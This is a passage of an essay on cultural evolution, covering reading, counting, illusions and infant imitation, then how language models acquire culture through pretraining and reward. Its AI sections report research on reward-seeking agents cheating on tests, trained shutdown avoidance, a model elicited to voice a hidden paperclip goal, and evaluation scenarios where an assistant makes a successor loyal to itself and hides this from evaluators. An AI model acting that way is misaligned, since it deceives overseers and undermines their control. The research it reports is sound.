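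This counts against the simple expectation that modern life makes everyone alike. It is not direct evidence for tradition, because countries did not modernise equally. If one country grew much richer and another did not, the two may have become less alike because their circumstances diverged.

### The same experiments around the world

Psychologists have also found a good deal of similarity between groups. In Many Labs 2, published in 2018, Richard Klein and many colleagues repeated 28 psychological experiments with 15,305 people in 125 samples from 36 countries and territories. They wanted to know how much the results depended on who took part and where.

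The results varied little between samples. About half of the original findings held up, and those that failed generally failed everywhere. The size of the effect varied noticeably between samples in 11 of the 28 experiments, but the variation was usually slight, and it was moderate in only one. Klein and his colleagues also divided the samples into two groups by how Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic their countries were, and found little difference between them.

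This is a reason for caution about blaming a failed experiment on the participants' culture. It is less of a problem for the studies of honour, work and farming. Around half of the experiments had little chance of revealing a cultural difference, because an effect that does not exist anywhere cannot differ between cultures. Many participants were also students, who may differ less across cultures than their grandparents did.

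Most of the experiments also measured how people react to a change, not how they usually behave. Suppose that a reworded appeal raises the share of people who give to charity from 20% to 30% in one country and from 60% to 70% in another. A project like Many Labs 2 would record the same effect in both countries, an increase of ten percentage points. But people in the second country would be more than twice as likely to give, and tradition or circumstances would have to explain that difference.

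## Does culture change how people think or only what they think?

Groups that differ in how often they fight, work or share may still use the same mental processes. According to the theory of cognitive gadgets, people learn some of those processes from one another. Researchers have looked for evidence of this in reading, counting, vision and imitation, and the results differ across the four.

To show that culture changes how people think, evidence must show that people gained a mental operation they could not perform before, or that they process the same sights and sounds differently. It must also show that the change came from other people, and not just from their surroundings. A change in the brain is not enough, because learning any fact changes the brain somehow.

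### Reading

The oldest known writing is a little over 5,000 years old, and most people could not read until the last two centuries. Natural selection can spread a trait in that time, as the rise of adult milk digestion among dairying peoples suggests. But that trait depends on small changes affecting a single gene, whereas reading requires vision, hearing and language to work together. Children whose ancestors had no writing also learn to read much as other children do, which they could not do if reading depended on genes that had spread only among literate peoples.

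Practised readers all use roughly the same patch of the brain to recognise written words. This patch, called the visual word form area, lies low on the left side, towards the back. In 2010 Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues scanned 63 adults in Brazil and Portugal to find out how learning to read affects this area. Ten could not read, 22 had learned as adults and 31 had learned as children.

*Mirror-Image Equivalence and Interhemispheric Mirror-Image Reversal* summarises the results. In people who could read, the area responded to writing, and written sentences activated the whole language network on the left side of the brain. Literacy was also associated with stronger responses in the brain areas that first process vision and in one that processes speech sounds. Most of these differences also appeared in people who had learned to read as adults, so they do not depend on learning to read in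 childhood.

Adults who cannot read are often poorer than those who can, and have usually had less schooling, so differences between the two groups may not come from reading itself. The late learners partly deal with this problem, because they too had missed school as children. A stronger approach is to scan the same people before and after they learn to read. Dehaene-Lambertz, Monzalvo and Dehaene (2018), in *The emergence of the visual word form*, scanned ten six-year-olds six or seven times before and during their first year at school. A response to written words appeared in the expected place within months. The same spots had responded weakly to pictures of tools before the children could read, and they kept this response while gaining a stronger one to words.

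The 2010 study found that the visual word form area responded less to faces in people who could read, and Dehaene and colleagues speculated that literacy might make people worse at recognising faces. In the children's scans, however, responses to faces stayed largely stable, and on the right side of the brain they grew as reading improved.

Ten children is a small group, and some of the change might have come with age. But similar changes occur in adults, whose brains develop more slowly. *A Systematic Review of MRI Neuroimaging for Education Research* describes a study of one adult learning to read. At first the visual word form area responded equally to words, faces and checkerboards, but its response to words rose steadily as the person's reading improved. *Learning to read alters cortico-subcortical cross-talk in the visual system of illiterates* (Skeide, Kumar and colleagues, 2017) describes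 a study that taught Indian adults to read for six months. The training strengthened the links between the visual cortex and deeper parts of the brain, most of all in those whose reading improved most.

Readers can also do things that people who can't read find difficult. People can usually ignore the difference between an object and its mirror image, since a cup is the same cup whichever way its handle points. Someone learning the Latin alphabet has to stop ignoring it to tell *b* from *d*. Literacy affects how people handle speech as well. José Morais and colleagues reported in 1979 that Portuguese adults who had never learned to read mostly failed when asked to remove the first sound from a spoken word, while adults from similar backgrounds who had learned to read late mostly succeeded.

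Reading also becomes automatic. If the word "green" is printed in red ink, people who can read take longer to name the colour of the ink, because they cannot help reading the word.

Reading therefore changes how people think. They learn from other people a fast, automatic process that their ancestors did not have. But this process develops in nearly the same place in everyone's brain, which suggests that evolved features of the brain determine where it can form. It also leaves much of vision unchanged. Dolan (2021), in *Carefully controlled study finds visual illusions are not affected by literacy*, reports that people experience illusions of shape and colour whether or not they can read.

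### Number words

Infants and many animals can tell small numbers of objects apart and can estimate larger ones. It is less clear whether someone can keep track of exactly nine objects without a word for nine. Debate over this question began with the Pirahã, a people of about 700 in the Brazilian Amazon whose language has no exact number words.

In 2004 the psychologist Peter Gordon laid out a row of batteries and asked Pirahã adults to make a matching row. They made more mistakes as the numbers grew, even though they could have put one battery opposite each of his. Gordon concluded that they did not represent exact quantities above three.

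Frank, Everett and colleagues (2008), in *Number as a cognitive technology*, first checked what the Pirahã words meant. When they started with one spool of thread and added more, people called the single spool *hói*, so the word seemed to mean "one". But when they started with ten spools and took them away, people used *hói* for as many as six, so it probably means something like "few".

Researchers asked 14 adults to match rows of spools with balloons. *Linguistic Relativity and Numeric Cognition* (Caleb Everett, 2013) reports the results when Everett and the linguist Keren Madora gave the same tasks to 14 adults in another village.

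| Task | Correct, Frank and colleagues | Correct, Everett and Madora |
|---|---|---|
| Match a row lying parallel to one's own | 54 of 56 | 32 of 56 |
| Match a row pointing away from oneself | 24 of 56 | 24 of 56 |
| Match a row after the experimenter has covered it | 24 of 56 | 24 of 56 |

The two studies agree about the harder tasks, in which people have to remember a number from one place or moment to another. They disagree about the parallel-row task, which needs no counting. Frank and colleagues inferred that the Pirahã understand exact matching but lack a tool for remembering exact numbers. If Everett is right, the Pirahã struggle even to recognise that two large groups are equal.

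Everett thinks the villagers in the 2008 study had an advantage because Madora had lived in their village and tried to teach people to count with newly invented number words. MIT's *The relationship between culture and cognition / language*, by the group that ran the study, replies that none of the participants knew any number words, and none did well at the tasks where counting would have helped. It adds that people who fail to match a row exactly may think the experimenter only wants a rough match.

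Everett replies that the errors were too regular to come from confusion. They were typically about 15% of the number shown, as they would be if people were estimating. But someone who thought a rough match was good enough would also estimate, so the regularity cannot separate the two explanations. The 2008 results are better evidence about what people without number words can do, because anyone who misunderstood the task would be unlikely to get 54 of 56 rows right.

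Another weakness of comparing the Pirahã with English speakers is that the Pirahã do not use money or units of measurement, so they may simply have little practice at being exact. *Exact Number Concepts Are Limited to the Verbal Count Range* (Pitt, Gibson and Piantadosi, 2022) avoided this problem by comparing people within one society, the Tsimane' of Bolivia. The Tsimane' have a full set of number words, but adults differ in how many they know. Of the 30 adults in the study, half could count to somewhere between 6 and 20, and the other half could count past 40.

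In an experiment described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Counting Ability May Emerge From the “Cognitive Technology” of Number Words*, participants matched rows of pebbles. The experimenters added pebbles after a correct answer and removed some after a mistake. With parallel rows, the high counters made no errors, while the low counters were right 70% of the time when there were more than five pebbles. With a row pointing away from them, high counters became less accurate after 28 pebbles and low counters somewhere between 7 and 11. Each person switched from exact matching to estimating at or below the highest number they could count to.

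Nobody assigned the participants to learn more or fewer number words, so someone who had spent longer at school might both count higher and be more used to exact tasks. But schooling alone would not explain why the range in which people were exact so often ended below the highest number they could count to, and did not go beyond it. One would expect that pattern if they were using the words to do the task.

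Da Silva Sinha, Sabino and colleagues tested 12 speakers of Awetý, a language with exactly 20 number words, based on hands and feet (*Numerical cognition in speakers of an Amazonian language*, April 2026). The word for twelve, for example, refers to a pair of toes. With groups of up to 20, the speakers were correct about 95–97% of the time when matching blocks they could see, and about 88–92% of the time when matching knocks they had just heard. Speakers of Brazilian Portuguese did slightly better, but the differences were not statistically reliable. This fits the results from the Tsimane', though the decisive test would have used groups larger than 20.

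People can be exact about quantities without number words. *Verbal counting and the timing of number acquisition* reports that Aboriginal children in northern Australia, whose languages have no words for high exact numbers, did as well on some number tasks as English-speaking children in Melbourne. The Aboriginal children tracked the objects by their positions, while the Melbourne children mostly used words. Emma Young, a science writer for the British Psychological Society, notes that the beads of an abacus can also represent very large numbers without words.

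Evidence also suggests that understanding exact equality and being able to count are partly separate. The MIT group found that Tsimane' children usually acquire both at about the same time, around age eight. But some children could count without understanding exact equality, and others understood it before they could count. *The Cultural Origins of Symbolic Number* (O'Shaughnessy, Gibson and Piantadosi, 2021) argues against the view that people are born with a system for exact numbers. Even if that argument is right, a child might work out the idea of equality from handling objects, without being taught to count.

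Counting adds to how people think by letting them hold an exact large number in mind and use it later, but it does not replace the older ability to estimate. When the MIT group occupied English speakers' verbal memory with another task, the speakers matched large numbers somewhat as the Pirahã did. Counting is therefore more like a mental tool than a permanent change in how people perceive quantity.

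### Visual illusions

The Müller-Lyer illusion consists of two lines of equal length, one with ordinary arrowheads at its ends and the other with the arrowheads reversed. The line with reversed arrowheads looks longer, even to people who have just measured both.

In the 1960s the psychologist Marshall Segall and colleagues tested nearly 2,000 people from 16 cultures on versions of the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which a line with reversed arrowheads looks longer than an equal line with ordinary ones. American students in Evanston, Illinois, were strongly affected, while some groups, such as the San hunter-gatherers of southern Africa, hardly seemed to see the illusion. Segall suggested that the difference came from growing up around carpentered corners. Reversed arrowheads resemble the far corner of a room, where the walls meet the ceiling and floor, and ordinary ones resemble the near corner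 of a box. People used to such corners might learn to see the line with reversed arrowheads as more distant, and so as longer. The finding became a popular example of psychologists' mistake in treating Western students as typical human beings.

Amir and Firestone (2025), in *Is visual perception WEIRD?*, argue that the Müller-Lyer illusion is almost certainly not a product of culture. Some of their best evidence comes from animals. Experimenters trained guppies to swim to the longer of two lines for food, then showed them the illusion, and the fish chose the line that looks longer to people. The guppies had grown up in a transparent tank with gravel and plants, where they could see only corners that pointed away from them, yet they responded to both kinds of arrowhead. Pigeons, parakeets, horses and bearded dragons also appear to see the illusion, although one study of pet dogs found no sign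 of it.

Ordinary countryside may be enough to explain the illusion. In 2005 Catherine Howe and Dale Purves used a laser scanner to measure the distance to every point in a set of outdoor scenes. They found that patterns matching a line with reversed arrowheads were more likely to come from physically longer objects. Scenes with buildings showed the same tendency, but no more strongly.

The Müller-Lyer illusion also works with curves or dots in place of arrowheads, and by touch. In a Japanese experiment, blindfolded people ran a finger along raised lines, and one line had to be about 30% longer than the other before the two felt equal, compared with 28% for vision. Seeing corners in rooms cannot easily explain this, because corners project arrowhead shapes onto the eye but not onto a fingertip. Amir and Firestone add that people born blind see the illusion once surgery has given them sight.

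Amir and Firestone also question the evidence that cultures differ. Long before Segall, the anthropologist W. H. R. Rivers found that the Urális and Sholagas, two forest peoples in India, experienced the illusion more strongly than English people did, which is the opposite of what the carpentry theory predicts. According to Amir and Firestone, the historical results as a whole are inconsistent, and later writers often misreported them.

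These arguments are very strong against the claim that carpentry creates the illusion, but weaker against the claim that surroundings somewhat change its strength, because the fact that guppies see the illusion doesn't show whether every human group sees it equally strongly. However, the comparison of scenes with and without buildings is evidence against the most obvious way surroundings could strengthen it.

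Ivan Kroupin and colleagues have since reported much larger differences using another picture. The Coffer illusion looks to most Western viewers like rows of sunken rectangular panels on an old door, but it also contains circles. In *Major urban-rural differences in perception of a visual illusion*, 97% of participants in Britain and the United States saw only rectangles or saw them first. Among Himba people from traditional villages in Namibia, 96% saw only circles or saw them first. *Visual illusions reveal wide range of cross-cultural differences in visual perception* extends the comparison to several other illusions. Rural Namibians often did not see what was obvious to British and American participants, and vice versa.

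Kroupin and colleagues take these results as evidence against Amir and Firestone's view that culture has little effect on vision. But the two lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion are equal, so anyone who sees one as longer is mistaken, whereas the Coffer picture contains both rectangles and circles. Many people can find the circles once they know about them. The Coffer result may therefore concern which shapes people notice first, rather than how the eye and brain measure what is there. The headline figures also combine villagers who saw circles first and then rectangles with those who never saw the rectangles, and it matters a good deal how many were in each group.

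The villagers may also differ from city dwellers in their experience of school, printed pictures and screens, which can affect results. When the MIT group asked Tsimane' adults to judge which of two sets of dots was larger, those with less than three years of schooling did worse on a computer than with printed cards, while those with more schooling did equally well on both. Discomfort with a screen seems unlikely to make people report circles, but unfamiliarity with drawings of panels and doors might.

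Even if growing up among right angles explains the Himba results, it would be an unusual kind of cultural influence. Cognition and Culture's *Culture and Perception, part II* makes this point about the Müller-Lyer illusion. Culture would act indirectly, by changing what people build and so what they see. Nobody would have to teach or imitate a way of seeing, because a child who grew up in a city would learn it individually, by looking around at what other people had built.

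The Müller-Lyer illusion is no longer good evidence that culture creates basic features of vision. The Himba results are good evidence that groups can differ greatly in what they see first in an ambiguous picture, but they don't establish the cause. Testing Himba people who moved to a town at different ages would help show whether early surroundings matter more than schooling or familiarity with pictures.

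### Imitation in newborns

Newborns have never seen their own faces, so if they can copy facial expressions, imitation cannot be entirely learned. In 1977 the psychologists Andrew Meltzoff and Keith Moore reported that babies two to three weeks old copied adults who stuck out their tongues or opened their mouths. The finding entered the textbooks, but other researchers had trouble repeating it.

Young babies stick out their tongues for many reasons. Susan Jones found that four-week-olds did so more often when they heard music. A baby who finds an adult's tongue interesting might therefore stick out its own without copying the adult. To rule this out, researchers have to show that a baby sticks out its tongue more in response to a tongue than to other interesting sights.

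Janine Oostenbroek and colleagues carried out the most thorough test of whether young babies imitate in 2016. They presented 106 babies, at one, three, six and nine weeks old, with two moving objects and nine human actions, including facial expressions, hand gestures and sounds. The babies were just as likely to produce each action after seeing or hearing something else. They stuck out their tongues more in response to a tongue than to some of the other displays, but not all. With only one or two comparisons, researchers could easily have mistaken this for imitation.

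In 2018, Meltzoff and colleagues listed 11 flaws that they thought had biased the design of the study by Oostenbroek's team towards finding no imitation. They also reanalysed the data and reported that the babies had copied tongue protrusion at all four ages. Oostenbroek's team rejected this conclusion, and much of the disagreement is about which displays make a fair comparison.

In 2021, Jacqueline Davis and colleagues, including several members of Oostenbroek's team, published a meta-analysis of earlier studies, combining 336 results from 33 groups of newborns. On average the babies did appear to imitate, and the effect was fairly large, at about two-thirds of a standard deviation. But the results varied widely, and the variation was related to which researchers had done the work, not to any of 13 differences in method.

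Davis and colleagues offer two explanations. Some laboratories may know how to get newborns to imitate, using details of procedure that nobody has recorded. Or newborns may not imitate at all, and the positive results may come from researchers' freedom to choose how to run and analyse their studies. We can't use the average to choose between these explanations, because we would expect the same average under either. To settle the question, laboratories with opposing expectations would have to agree on a procedure and an analysis in advance, and then all carry them out.

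The evidence for a general ability to imitate at birth is weak. Even the defenders' reanalysis supports only one action, which babies also perform when excited. This removes a serious objection to the view that people learn to imitate, but it does not prove that view, because inherited abilities can appear long after birth, as walking does, and imitation might too.

The case for learning therefore depends on how experience affects imitation, but the experiments with robots tested only adults, who could already imitate people. Researchers could learn more by asking some parents, chosen at random, to copy their babies' expressions every day for several months. If those babies later imitated new facial movements no better than other babies, the result would seriously weaken the learning account.

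## Three views of culture in artificial minds

The developers of a language model choose nearly all the material it learns from, whereas no experimenter can control everything a baby sees. Most of that material is human writing. Researchers disagree about whether the model is a tool for using human culture, a carrier of it, or mainly a product of the rewards it receives in later training.

### Making a language model

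In the first stage, pretraining, the model receives part of a book, a forum discussion or some computer code and predicts what comes next. After each round of predictions, an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the real continuation more probable. In *Machine culture* (2023), Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues reported that some models had been trained on hundreds of billions of words.

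Predicting text can require considerable skill, as *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) explains. For example, a model has to be able to multiply to continue a worked solution to 347 × 28. To continue a story in which two colleagues want the same job, it has to keep track of what each of them wants and knows.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but is not a dependable assistant. In post-training, developers use conversations to adjust the model so that good responses become more likely. Much of this is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces responses and training strengthens those that score well. The scores may come from human raters, another model trained to predict their ratings, or a program that checks whether an answer is correct. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) lists three ingredients: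 a base model, a reward function that gives the scores, and a set of prompts. The base model matters because reward can strengthen only what the model already does sometimes.

### A cultural technology

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) think it is a mistake to see these models primarily as intelligent agents. They compare them to writing and print, which let people use what others know, and to markets and bureaucracies, which summarise more information than anyone could take in. A buyer who knows the price of wheat does not need to know about the harvests behind it. Similarly, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants whose letters the model learned from.

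Summaries leave things out, and this can favour some people over others. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, give the example of grain grades in nineteenth-century Chicago, which let buyers trade without inspecting every load. But the owners of grain elevators could mix good grain with worse until the mixture just qualified for a higher grade, at the farmers' expense. Farrell and Shalizi expect language models to have blind spots too, especially in rare or new situations, because they are trained to perform well on average.

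Shalizi's earlier blog post, *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* (2025), borrows a distinction from the historian Jacques Barzun. Intelligence belongs to individuals and dies with them, whereas "intellect" is intelligence that a community has stored up. For example, millions of people who could never have invented the alphabet can learn it. Shalizi thinks models offer intellect, and he compares worrying that they might become uncontrollable minds to having nightmares about a library's card catalogue.

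Gopnik's version of the view emphasises discovery. In *Large language models are cultural technologies. What might that mean?*, Farrell explains Gopnik's argument that children find out how the world works by experimenting, while language models learn from text that people produced. Language models can therefore pass on discoveries but are poorly placed to make them. They resemble the copiers in Rogers' model, who depend on others to keep checking the environment.

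That claim is now hard to defend. AI agents, which are language models that use tools and work in many steps, finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have also proved theorems that nobody had proved before, so no library could have supplied the proofs. Farrell and colleagues say that intelligent agents perceive and act on a changing world, build and revise models of it, and devise new goals. A coding agent that runs a program, reads the error message and tries a different repair is acting and revising, though only inside a computer.

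A defender can answer that a new proof recombines known techniques, but so does most human mathematics. A better answer is that a separate program checks whether the proof is valid, which suggests that the discovery belongs to the whole system of model, tools and checker. But that system is much less like a card catalogue than a model alone is. The defender's best remaining point is that people still choose most of the problems.

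Farrell and colleagues allowed that future systems might be agents, but denied that simply enlarging existing designs would produce them. Today's agents don't refute this, because they have also had much more reinforcement learning. The account of where a model's knowledge comes from also still holds, but it doesn't follow that the model cannot add to that knowledge.

James Evans, who co-wrote the 2025 article, has since helped describe AI in both ways. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans, 2026) still calls AI a cultural and social technology rather than a humanlike mind, but also calls it "a new actor" that is changing the culture it describes.

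### Carriers of human culture

Brinkmann and colleagues use the term "machine culture" for culture that machines generate or help to pass on. They take their definition of culture from Richerson and Boyd but drop the condition that cultural information must come from the same species. Under this definition, people and machines can learn culturally from each other.

"Machine Culture" (Brinkmann et al., 2023) argues that machines now affect all three parts of cultural evolution: the variety of ideas, how people pass them on, and which ones spread. Its clearest evidence comes from the board game Go. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol, partly with moves no human expert would have expected. Professional players' decisions had barely improved since 1950, but they improved suddenly after the match. The players copied some of the program's moves and began to find new ones of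 their own.

AlphaGo first learned from records of human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used none and reached a superhuman level after playing 4.9 million games against itself in three days. Brinkmann and colleagues contrast such programs with language models, which mainly learn to reproduce what people have produced.

Their article is mostly about what machines do to human culture. Other researchers use human culture to explain how the models themselves behave, through the idea of a persona. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the traits, values and style that stay the same across everything one speaker writes. Someone may write formally at work and casually to friends but have the same values in both. A model that can infer a writer's persona will be better at predicting what that person writes.

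Marks and colleagues propose that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many personas, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They compare the model to an author and the Assistant to a character. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* warns that the Assistant may inherit unintended values if post-training assembles it from fragments of many speakers.

One of their examples needs a cultural explanation as much as a summit cross does. Researchers asked Claude Opus 4, a model made by Anthropic, how it differed from other assistants, and wrote the start of its private reasoning for it, a sentence about not revealing its secret goal. The model completed the sentence with "making paperclips". Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that post-training had encouraged this goal, but an AI that takes over the world to make paperclips is a stock figure in writing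 about AI. The researchers' sentence had already given the model a secret goal, so the example shows where the content of that goal came from, but not that Claude wanted to make paperclips.

Anthropic's *The persona selection model* says that human-like behaviour seems to be the default and that the company would not know how to train an assistant that lacked it. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that internal patterns linked to character traits appeared early, within the first 0.22% of one model's pretraining, and that post-training changed how they were expressed but did not erase them.

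### If ideas can change an AI's goals

Kokotajlo, who compared the ideas in a mind to the crew of a ship, drew tentative conclusions about AI in 2020. If an AI's goals depend on its ideas, it may have no stable goal, because new ideas could replace the old ones in ways that are hard to predict. Developers should then expect its goals to differ from the ones they intended. Methods that work on a simple system may also fail on one that can hold more complex ideas.

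Deployment makes this worse, because developers send an AI into the world to learn and act for them and cannot know which ideas it will encounter. Kokotajlo described a scenario in which early AIs hold ordinary human ideas and seem perfectly well-behaved. Later, when the AIs are far more numerous and perhaps smarter, ideas that never caught on among humans begin to spread among them.

Donald Hobson objected that even if ideas have a large effect on human behaviour, that is no reason to expect the same of an AI. Kokotajlo replied that he was only asking what would follow if ideas did affect AIs this way, and invited arguments that AIs would be less susceptible than people. Daniel Filan suggested considering the kind of AI. A physics simulator would be a poor host for most human ideas, but a language model might be very receptive, because those ideas affect what people type.

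Hobson was right about AI in general, since AlphaGo Zero mastered Go without any human ideas about how to play. Pretraining is a good reason to expect language models to start with human ideas, but it doesn't show that later ideas will change their goals. Developers usually leave a model's parameters fixed once training ends, so a persuasive argument may affect the rest of a conversation but not the next one, whereas a religious convert keeps the new belief. Kokotajlo's concern therefore applies more to agents that save notes for later use, or to models trained on past conversations.

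### What reward selects

Other researchers expect reinforcement learning to explain the behaviour that matters most, especially in very capable systems. Redwood Research's *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* treats training as selection among patterns of thought. It defines a "motivation" as any pattern that favours actions expected to lead to a particular result, even one as small as closing a bracket in code. Some people predict that powerful AIs will pursue reward itself, others that they will have a collection of habits suited to different contexts, and others an almost arbitrary long-term goal. All three would produce behaviour that scores well in training.

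Suppose a coding agent gets a reward whenever its program passes a set of tests. It might write good programs because it aims to produce working software or because it aims to pass tests, and its behaviour in training could be the same either way. If the agent later meets a badly designed test, it will still try to write working software if that is its aim, but it may look for a way to cheat if its aim is to pass. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* stresses that nearly identical behaviour in training can therefore lead to radically different results.

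Reward-seeking is a popular hypothesis because it is simple. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* points out that an agent that wanted reward could aim for it directly, whereas one that wanted paperclips would have to work out that scoring well now might help it make paperclips later. Varied training may also favour reward-seeking, because working out what the grader rewards helps with nearly every kind of problem, unlike a trick that works on only one. A commenter on *Physics of RL*, a post that puts this reasoning into mathematical form, adds that the effect depends on whether what a model learns in one setting carries over to others. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), which tests the hypothesis on OpenAI's o3, calls reward-seeking a "natural attractor" as this kind of training expands.

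Reward can also spread traits that nobody was trying to reward. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that the Price equation, which separates selection from transformation in a changing tradition, also describes reinforcement learning. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, half confident and half hesitant, and 30 of the confident answers and 20 of the hesitant ones are correct. If training made the model reproduce only its correct answers, the confident share would rise from 50% to 60%, since 30 of the 50 correct answers were confident. If each kind of answer stayed as accurate as before, another round would raise the share to 69%, even though training rewarded only correctness. Real training moves in smaller steps, but Soubki and colleagues found that their equation closely tracked how traits changed in actual models.

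How much reward changes a model probably depends on how long the training lasts. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found that short runs on mathematics problems made models much better at giving answers in the required format, but that they improved only modestly when the marking ignored format. This is weak evidence about the much longer runs behind the strongest models. Marks and colleagues expect that far more post-training would leave more room for goals that belong to no persona. They had not noticed personas becoming a worse guide to behaviour during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they describe this as an impression.

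The explanations based on culture and on reward are compatible. Pretraining supplies a range of possible behaviour, most of it from people, and reward makes some of that behaviour more common. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* acknowledges that the selection account omits what happens when an AI reflects on its own motives. The AI would presumably reflect using ideas it had learned from human writing.

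### People and models compared

| | A person | A language model |
|---|---|---|
| Learns from | Parents and playmates, later skilled or admired adults | Writers of the training text, including earlier chatbots; then raters and automatic graders |
| Copies | What people do and say | Patterns in text, and sometimes in images or sound |
| Keeps | Memories and habits, which change throughout life | Parameters, which stay fixed until developers train it again |
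| What selection favours | Variants that people prefer, or whose holders do well | Responses that score well, and models that customers choose |
| Who selects | Learners, usually without any overall plan | Developers and raters, then customers |

A child chooses whom to copy, but a language model in pretraining learns to predict every writer whose text the developers include. Shalizi explains that this training aims to reproduce the distribution of the text. If 60% of cookery writers recommend one recipe and 40% another, a language model that succeeded perfectly would recommend the first 60% of the time, which corresponds to random copying in the conformity model. If the developers set the language model always to give its most probable answer, it would recommend the first recipe every time, whereas full conformity in the three-person model would raise that recipe's share only to about 65%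 in one generation.

Later training can produce something closer to a human transmission bias. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports that assistants trained on stories picked up more habits from characters who resembled them, much as people tend to copy others like themselves.

The comparison is less exact for populations. Human traditions are spread over many different people, so a recipe that dies out in one village may survive in the next. Every conversation with a particular version of a chatbot uses the same parameters, so a trait that training strengthens can appear in all of them at once. The population in Soubki and colleagues' equation consists of a model's possible answers, not of individuals who learn from each other.

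Selection is also more deliberate than in most human traditions. Developers resemble animal breeders, and like early breeders they can change things unintentionally. Brinkmann and colleagues compare human raters to teachers who pick out a student's best solutions, but they note that training on such ratings has also made chatbots express stronger political views and a greater desire to avoid being shut down.

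People and language models also acquire drives and culture in opposite orders. Natural selection gave humans hunger, fear and an interest in other people long before any present-day tradition existed. A language model starts as random numbers, learns from human writing, and only then goes through selection by reward. Dawkins could call an idea selfish because it can spread at its holder's expense, as celibacy does among priests. A base model has no comparable interests for an idea to harm, but reward training can give it lasting tendencies that a new idea might then work against.

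## How much of a language model's behaviour comes from human culture?

If a language model gets its first habits from human writing, its answers should resemble those of the people who wrote most of it. Atari, Xue and colleagues tested this in 2023 in *Which Humans?*, using GPT, the OpenAI model then behind ChatGPT. They used the World Values Survey, in which 94,278 people in 65 countries answered questions about subjects such as religion, family, politics and trust. They asked GPT each question 1,000 times and compared its answers with each country's.

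GPT's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States and Uruguay, and least similar to those of people in countries such as Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan. For 49 of the countries, the researchers had a measure of cultural distance from the United States. The greater the distance, the less GPT resembled the people there (*r* = −0.70). Cultural distance accounted for about half of the variation between countries in how well GPT matched them.

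They also gave GPT the kind of pairing task that rice and wheat farmers did in Ningxia. GPT's balance between pairing by category and pairing by relationship was closest to that of people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland. When the researchers asked how an average person might describe themselves, GPT mostly listed personal characteristics rather than family ties or social roles, as people in rich Western countries tend to do.

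### Why resemblance does not show the cause

Atari and colleagues think the training text is the most likely cause, since people in rich Western countries wrote most of it. But GPT's resemblance to a country's people correlated even more strongly with national income (*r* = 0.85) than with cultural distance. Rich countries produce more online text, but their people may also have more in common with the developers and raters who shaped GPT in post-training. Text from any one group of countries would also not easily explain why GPT was unlike every human population in some respects.

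Language is another possible cause, because the researchers gave GPT the pairing and self-description tasks in English. *Cultural tendencies in generative AI* (Lu, Song and Zhang, 2025) compared GPT's answers to the same questions in Chinese and English. In Chinese, GPT put more weight on belonging to a group, and on context and relationships. MIT Sloan reports that ERNIE, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, showed the same differences between the two languages.

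A model uses the same parameters in both languages, so a general preference that its developers trained into it cannot explain why its answers change. The obvious explanation is that Chinese people wrote most of the Chinese text in its training data. But the model might also infer that someone who writes in Chinese expects answers typical of Chinese people, and it could give those answers without having adopted the values they express.

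Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of "cultural tendencies" in LLMs*, dispute the finding itself. Language models can give different answers when someone rewords a question or changes its layout. Switching a question from English to Chinese is therefore informative only if it changes the answers more than rewording the question in English does.

Even a robust difference between languages would leave the cause uncertain. To find out what the text contributes, researchers have to change it and keep everything else the same.

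### Changing what a model reads about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained four language models that differed mainly in what they read about AI. Each had 6.9 billion parameters and processed about 550 billion tokens, which are words or parts of words. One model received ordinary web text. For another, the researchers removed documents about AI or about hostile non-human minds such as HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and replaced this roughly 9% of the text by repeating other documents. The other two received the ordinary text plus invented documents, about 1% of the total, which showed AI systems in high-stakes situations behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

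The researchers then asked what an AI assistant would do in 4,174 situations, with two options in each. In one, the assistant is designing its successor. It can give the successor the goals its developers specified, or make it loyal to the assistant's own values and hide this from evaluators. About two-thirds of the questions described situations like those in the invented documents. They wrote no matching documents for the rest, to see whether any effect carried over to situations the documents didn't cover.

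| What the model read | Bad choices, situations like those in the documents | Bad choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The documents about well-behaved AI had a very large effect that carried over to situations they did not describe, while the documents about badly behaved AI had a small effect that did not carry over. Random guessing between two options would produce 50% bad choices, so neither 45% nor 51% suggests a strong tendency to behave badly. The experiment is much better evidence that good examples improve a model's choices than that bad examples make them worse.

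Other language models wrote the invented documents, so the comparison between ordinary text and text that doesn't discuss AI is more relevant to the influence of human culture. People wrote most of the text the researchers removed. Removing it reduced bad choices by 14 to 18 percentage points, but may also have left the model less able to understand what the questions were about.

All four models then went through the same post-training, with 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse responses. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text still made bad choices 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model that had read about well-behaved AI. But the model that had read about badly behaved AI now did better than the one trained on ordinary text, so models don't simply adopt the behaviour they read about. Tice and colleagues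 suggest that later training may remove bad behaviour more easily if the model has seen more of it early on.

The effect did not require long exposure either. In another version of the experiment, the researchers added the good documents only in the last 1% of the base model's training. After post-training, that model made bad choices 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model given them throughout.

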